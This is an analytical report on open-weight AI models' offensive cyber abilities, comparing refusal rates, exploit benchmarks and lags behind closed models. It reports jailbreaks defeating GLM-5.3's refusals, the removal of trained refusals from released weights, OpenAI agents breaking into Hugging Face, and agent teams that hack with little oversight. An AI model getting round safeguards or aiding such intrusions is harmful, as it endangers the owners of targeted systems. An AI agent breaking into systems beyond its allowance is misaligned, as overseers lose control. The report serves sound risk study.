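Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says the company wanted to complete safety evaluations and security hardening first.

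Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during the delay. Axios describes a tiered programme that gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available through ordinary subscriptions and Z.ai's paid service for developers. A likely explanation is KrASIA's report that Z.ai limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme. In that case, ordinary customers could use the rest of the model.

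Z.ai's restrictions resembled OpenAI's identity checks for high-risk security work, but they were temporary. A company can't verify who is using a model on somebody else's computer.

The delay also didn't cover the whole GLM-5.3 series. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, while the full model's weights were still unavailable. Anthropic's researchers later used Flash to build a Chrome exploit. Flash's weights, like those of GLM-5.2, are under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. When Flash was released, Z.ai had not announced the licence for the full GLM-5.3. Its terms matter to companies that want to build products on the model, but even a strict licence would do little to deter criminals.

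Two weeks may have been enough for the partners to find some flaws, but it was very little time to get them fixed. Even in November, Anthropic knew of patches for only a small share of the flaws it had reported.

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had achieved no code execution on ExploitBench. That result was weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, which is much better at building exploits. OpenAI's warning is self-interested because it competes with Z.ai, but later results support the concern about the model's ability.

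### What the models refuse

Refusal rates depend heavily on whether the evaluator asks an openly malicious question or gives the model a technical task. The table compares the results of Reflection AI's conversation test with those of other evaluators who had the same models do offensive work.

| Model | Harmful cyber requests refused or redirected | Behaviour on offensive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.8% | Occasional refusals, mostly in reverse engineering; a few repeat attempts were enough to get a result |
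| GLM-5.2 | 71.7% | No refusals on ten exploit-building tasks |
| Kimi K3 | 67.0% | Attempted exploits and simulated attacks |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.2% | No refusals in 13 long attack scenarios |

Reflection AI used 100 human-written conversations on cyber offence. In about half of them, the user tried to get around the model's limits. Reflection AI ran each conversation three times and had another language model classify the replies. Any attempt to answer a harmful request counted as a failure, even if the reply was vague, so the table doesn't show how often a model gave useful help.

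Beam scored highest on this test, at 88.9%. Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer scored 87.8%, and gpt-oss scored 81.2%. Beam's result deserves some caution because Reflection AI designed the test, trained Beam with a similar scoring system, and used the test to guide development. That advantage doesn't affect the comparison among the Chinese models. V4 Pro clearly refused less than the other three, whose scores are close enough that chance could explain their order.

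GLM-5.3 refused more often than GLM-5.2 in 13 of the test's 15 categories of harm. The exceptions were privacy and cyber, the area that had led Z.ai to delay the release. The drop in the cyber refusal rate could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that the extra safety work made GLM-5.3 more likely to refuse harmful cyber requests.

CAISI ran the most direct comparison of refusals on questions and on tasks, using GLM-5.2. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks.

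Requests for help building an exploit look much the same whether they come from criminals or security researchers, so a model that refused all such work would be useless to many defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic address this partly by verifying users' identities and monitoring their activity across many requests. A model running on a private machine can base its decision to help only on the current conversation, and the user can lie about the purpose.

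The refusal rates also describe the models as released, but once the weights are public, someone can remove the trained refusals altogether. CAISI tried to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards only by changing its prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A company that hosts an open model can add its own filters and monitoring, but an attacker can choose another host or run the model privately.

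## How far open models trail, and which safeguard levels they reached

Open-weight models took four to six months to match the closed models for which OpenAI and Anthropic added cyber safeguards in February 2026. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Open models remain far behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical in cyber.

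### Measuring the lag by matching scores

The simplest way to measure the lag is to run an open model and several older closed models on the same tests, find the closed model with the nearest score, and count the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag on these tasks was 4.3 months (131 days).

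The selection of closed models limits this method's precision. If GLM-5.2 had scored between Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) and Opus 4.6, its lag would have been between four and seven months. AISI would have needed to test another closed model from that winter to narrow that range.

The closed model used to measure the lag must also have been among the best when it came out. On AISI's simulated networks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the closed frontier in cyber. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks must therefore be more than seven months. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro both trail by 4 to 7 months, which fits GLM-5.2 but is too short for V4 Pro on this kind of test.

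### Measuring the lag with CAISI's ability scores

CAISI's method, based on item response theory, puts every model on one scale of ability. The method is easiest to follow in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance of success means odds of 1, and a 90% chance means odds of 9.

In the underlying formula, a model with ability θ has odds of e^(θ − δ) of solving a task of difficulty δ. The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on their abilities, because the difficulty cancels. On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds, so a gap of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving any task by 10^(*d*/400).

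CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1260, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead therefore means its odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14).

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The difference is largest on tasks that V4 Pro usually fails. Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and the multiplier is between 11 and 18.

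These two scores measure general ability, so the multiplier of 14 does not estimate how much better GPT-5.5 is at hacking. Cyber is one of five domains that CAISI weights equally, alongside software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro's cyber result came from a single CTF benchmark, and CAISI estimated part of that result.

The CTF percentages can't provide that estimate either. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the challenges and V4 Pro 32%, which makes GPT-5.5's overall odds of success about five times as high. But averaging over easy and hard tasks makes this ratio smaller than the ratio on individual tasks. For example, if V4 Pro solved half of a benchmark's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, it would average 47.5%. If GPT-5.5 had 14 times V4 Pro's odds on every task, it would average 71%, and its overall odds would be only 2.7 times V4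 Pro's.

CAISI converts points to months by plotting scores against release dates and fitting a trend line through the leading US models. V4 Pro trailed by about eight months, level with GPT-5 from August 2025. If GPT-5 had about 800 points then and GPT-5.5 had 1260 in April 2026, the US frontier gained between 50 and 60 points a month. At that pace, the 28-point margin on V4 Pro's score equals only about half a month.

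The choice of tests matters much more than that margin. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, it was within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics, where most strong models score above 90%. But it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming benchmark that CAISI kept private, and 46% against 79% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning. A suite of mostly public mathematics tests would have produced a much shorter estimate of the lag.

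### Why the estimates differ

| Open model | Evaluator | What it tested | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January–September 2025 | UK AISI | Cyber | – | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
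| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | – | About 4 months |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the institutes comes from what they tested. CAISI estimated GLM-5.2's cyber ability separately and found the model closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. Both institutes matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to that of the same closed model. CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro trails the frontier by eight months is also compatible with AISI's estimate of five, because AISI tested only cyber.

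In cyber, open models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, although AISI has few such networks and treats that result as weaker evidence.

The institutes also compare different groups of models. AISI compares open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 this makes little difference because Chinese companies published the strongest open models. If a US company released a stronger one, AISI's gap would shrink but CAISI's would not.

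Some researchers instead measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in 50% of attempts. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of one such study, puts GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, 5.7 months behind the best closed models of its day. It also reports that the time horizons of recent models double every 5.7 months, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as those closed models could.

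The token budget can distort the measured lag. In the same summary, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. That is about 1.8 doublings, or as much as ten months of progress at the recent pace. Some of the gain probably came from having a second try. Even so, giving open and closed models different budgets could easily create or hide a lag of several months.

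AISI's figures suggest that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. The evidence is moderate because the 2025 range comes from internal tests and the later range from only two open models. CAISI's cyber estimates show no further narrowing over the summer. Closed models took 61 days to get from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, open models kept pace with closed ones over that period but did not catch up.

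All these lags are as of the day the open model came out, when the gap is smallest. The gap then grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open model. In late October, Irregular still had no stronger open-weight result than GLM-5.3's, and Mythos Preview was nearly seven months old. An attacker who depends on open models is therefore four months behind at best, and further behind for most of the time between releases.

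### Which closed models have open models matched?

The table shows the number of months from the closed model's announcement to the publication of the open model's weights. Until the weights are public, the developer can control who uses the model.

| Closed model | Safeguard | First open model to match | Test | Months | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | General release with misuse monitoring | GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's short tasks; CAISI's cyber score (Opus 4.6 only) | 4.3 | Strong |
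| GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | As above | Kimi K3 | Long attacks: CyScenarioBench for GPT-5.3-Codex, The Last Ones for Opus 4.6 | 5.7 | Moderate: few attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No general release | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench | About 4.7 | Good for the same general level, weak for equality |
| Claude Mythos Preview | As above | None shown | The Last Ones | – | Weak: few attempts with Kimi K3, no published result for GLM-5.3 |
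| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cyber functions for selected testers only | None | ExploitBench, CyScenarioBench | – | Strong evidence of a large gap |

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the February models

The match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is convincing because two institutes reached it with different tests. AISI used its own 70 short tasks, while CAISI fitted results from exploit building and capture-the-flag puzzles together with older benchmark results. AISI also matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High.

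CyberGym results would put the match earlier. GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% in a run submitted by Z.ai, compared with 66% for Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests. This comparison is weaker evidence than the institutes', in which one evaluator ran both models. Z.ai and Anthropic may have used different harnesses and limits, and CyberGym's standard version gives the model a description of the flaw to look for.

GLM-5.2 did not match Opus 4.6 on long attacks, stalling about five steps earlier on The Last Ones (TLO). Kimi K3 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on TLO in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. It also completed at least one scenario in CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none. By the time Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, open models had therefore matched the February models on both short tasks and long attacks, although it took two models to do so.

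OpenAI's High rating is harder to apply to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 because no published results show how either model would do on all three tests behind the rating. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating only as a precaution.

Under that precautionary rule, GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model with the strongest case for High. A model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find unknown browser flaws and combine them into an exploit, but experts guided that work, so it doesn't prove the model can do all of it alone. Still, a developer that applied OpenAI's February reasoning to GLM-5.3 would have found it very hard to rule out High.

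XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, thought the older GLM-5.2 would have counted as the next Mythos if Z.ai had released it six months sooner, Aspen Digital reports. In December 2025, GLM-5.2 probably would have beaten every publicly available model on short cyber tasks. But XBOW's comparison is too generous about building complete exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most. Mythos Preview stood out mainly because it could build them, and GLM-5.2 built none on ExploitBench.

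### GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview

Cheng and colleagues wrote that exploit building was a primary reason for restricting Mythos Preview. An open model that matches Mythos Preview at building exploits is therefore more relevant to Anthropic's decision than one that matches it at finding described flaws.

GLM-5.3's results are close to Mythos Preview's. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July and GLM-5.3 at about 61% in September. The September score is GLM-5.3's best of three runs, and CAISI may have pooled its July runs differently, so the higher score is not evidence that GLM-5.3 is better.

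Other tests suggest a larger gap. ExploitBench's creators ran Mythos Preview three times, and it achieved code execution on 18 flaws across those runs. Japan AISI ran GLM-5.3 once, and it achieved code execution on seven. More runs would probably have raised GLM-5.3's count, but it's unclear whether it would have reached 18.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's often-quoted comparison, in which GLM-5.3 trails by 54.4% to 78.0%, was with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April, so GLM-5.3 could trail Mythos 5 by this much and still match Mythos Preview.

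Kimi K3's results are almost the opposite of GLM-5.3's. Ten attempts on TLO were too few to distinguish its completion rate from that of the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. But it built no complete exploit on ExploitBench, so it did not match Mythos Preview at building exploits, the skill that led to the restriction.

No single open model has been shown to match Mythos Preview on both exploits and simulated networks. GLM-5.3 may well match it, since its results on Irregular's long scenarios suggest it would do at least as well as Kimi K3 on TLO. An attacker could also use both models in one operation, with GLM-5.3 building the exploit and either model working through the network, but the models' separate scores don't show how effective that would be.

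Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3's results on long attacks followed a progression Irregular had already seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Irregular doesn't identify a closed model at the same point in that progression, so the comparison doesn't show how many months GLM-5.3 trails.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. GLM-5.3 followed 129 days (4.2 months) later, and Z.ai published its weights about half a month after that. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic write that the limited release of Mythos Preview let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during this head start. Only about 12% of the vulnerabilities on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard had known patches by early November. Some had been reported only recently, but the low share suggests that a lead of four or five months is too short to fix most of what a new model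 finds.

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and a determined attacker might succeed where simple techniques failed. GLM-5.3's exact bypass rate matters less because users can remove its refusals.

### The distance to GPT-6 Astra

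Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 scored between 52% and 61%, depending on the evaluator and the number of runs. The true gap is probably larger, since Astra might also have solved harder tasks. Item response theory doesn't solve this problem, because a perfect score sets a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. Evaluators need harder tasks to measure how far ahead Astra is.

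Open models also clearly trail on long attacks. Astra completed 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios, while GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13. Qazinform reports that Irregular also recorded a closed-model result of 12 of 12. Astra solved more than a third of the FrontierCyber challenges, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had solved none.

Open models come closest to Astra in sessions with experts. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened browser, and Anthropic's researchers built a browser exploit with GLM-5.3. But OpenAI's Critical level concerns what a model can do with no human involved, or with only a general goal, so an exploit that experts helped GLM-5.3 build is weak evidence that the model reaches that level.

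If AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months held for Astra, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. This projection relies on a trend from a handful of models, and AISI warned in July that past lags did not predict whether open models would repeat the larger jumps made in April. GLM-5.3 has since repeated much of Mythos Preview's jump in exploit building, which makes a similar lag for Astra more plausible, but one repetition is weak evidence for a forecast.

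### The dispute over what a match means

In April, Anthropic warned that if such capabilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". After testing GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models had "now arrived", and that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. They acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned on 17 August that open models with near-frontier skills would probably accelerate threats.

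Neither company said how many more attacks it expected or by when, so the warnings are hard to test. A modest rise would fit them, and so would few attacks in autumn followed by many in winter.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the important change came with the weaker open model. Organised crime depends on many specialised jobs, including selling access to hacked networks and moving money, and no single task holds most of it back. On this view, criminals gain most from agents that help with all of these jobs. Saxe describes teams of agents that run on hardware no AI company can see, breaking into networks and spreading through them while a person checks in only occasionally.

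This argument could hold even if GLM-5.2 can't build advanced exploits or finish a 32-step attack alone, because a person can take over when an agent gets stuck, and many real break-ins need only a stolen password or an old, unpatched flaw. The available tests don't check the argument well because they measure what a model does without help. A study that timed criminals' typical tasks with and without GLM-5.2 would be more informative than another ExploitBench score.

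Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, revisits the main opposing argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he accepted had reached Mythos Preview's level. He pointed out that more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public sign that much had changed. He expected such a leak to lead to more security incidents, but thought they would speed up an existing trend rather than cause a sudden break.

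Lambert also argues that people who warned about open models made a falsifiable prediction that current open models would cause unprecedented harm by crippling computer infrastructure. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". He considers the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, but says any chaos has so far been confined to organisations running large digital products.

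A quiet month is real evidence against the most dramatic predictions, because people would probably have noticed if GLM-5.3 had let ordinary criminals disable hospitals or power grids at will. It is weak evidence against the milder claim that the model makes attacks cheaper and more common. Attackers need time to build the model into their operations, victims may take months to discover a break-in, and many never announce one. Fasano and colleagues made a claim of this milder kind, so Lambert's argument does little to refute it.

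On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous about it", and noted that he was not a cyber expert. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He credited people in AI safety with describing this more soberly as a new period of instability. He still thought that people would muddle through and patch the most urgent problems.

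Lambert uses Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, built with GLM-5.3, to show that an exploit is one step among several, since the attacker still has to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. Saxe also thinks that no single task holds criminals back, but expects open models to help with the other steps as well. They disagree about how much those other steps slow attackers down once cheap agents can do some of the work, and neither has measured that.

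### Attacks and disclosures since GLM-5.3's release

Lambert changed his tone because of what some called "Black October". In the second half of the month, researchers disclosed a run of critical vulnerabilities, including one nicknamed PHP2Shell and another affecting GitLab, a platform for storing and managing software code. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber incident responders were under strain. On 29 October, TechCrunch reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because it suspected hackers had stolen billions.

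Lambert sees the strain on responders as a sign that the system is working, with more people and money going into repairs. That may be right, but responders would also be under strain if they were falling behind. He is more persuasive on Binance. Cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for years, so one more is weak evidence that AI is bringing new harm to society.

The rise in disclosures is also hard to interpret. A disclosure means someone found a flaw and told the public or the maintainers, which is usually what a defender does. Anthropic and its partners have been searching important software with closed models since April, and Z.ai opened its own disclosure programme in August. Both efforts would increase the number of published flaws even if no attacker used AI. Disclosures can still lead to attacks, because attackers can build exploits from published fixes. Epoch AI used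 GLM-5.3 to build exploits this way.

Lambert's account of October does not attribute any of these events to an open or a closed model. His post is a commentary and not an investigation, so this is no reason to conclude that open models played no part.

Investigators would struggle to identify an open model used in an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI could work out what had happened from its own records. Anthropic could document criminals' and spies' use of Claude because the requests passed through its service. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine leaves no such record with Z.ai. The victim may find the exploit, but code alone rarely shows which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. Public lists of AI-assisted attacks will therefore tend to overstate the share that involved closed models.

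Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A rise in attacks during October could have come from either release, from older models that attackers had learned to use well, or from causes unrelated to AI. Seized computers, leaked criminal chat logs or tools that contain calls to a particular model would be much better evidence than the timing of attacks.
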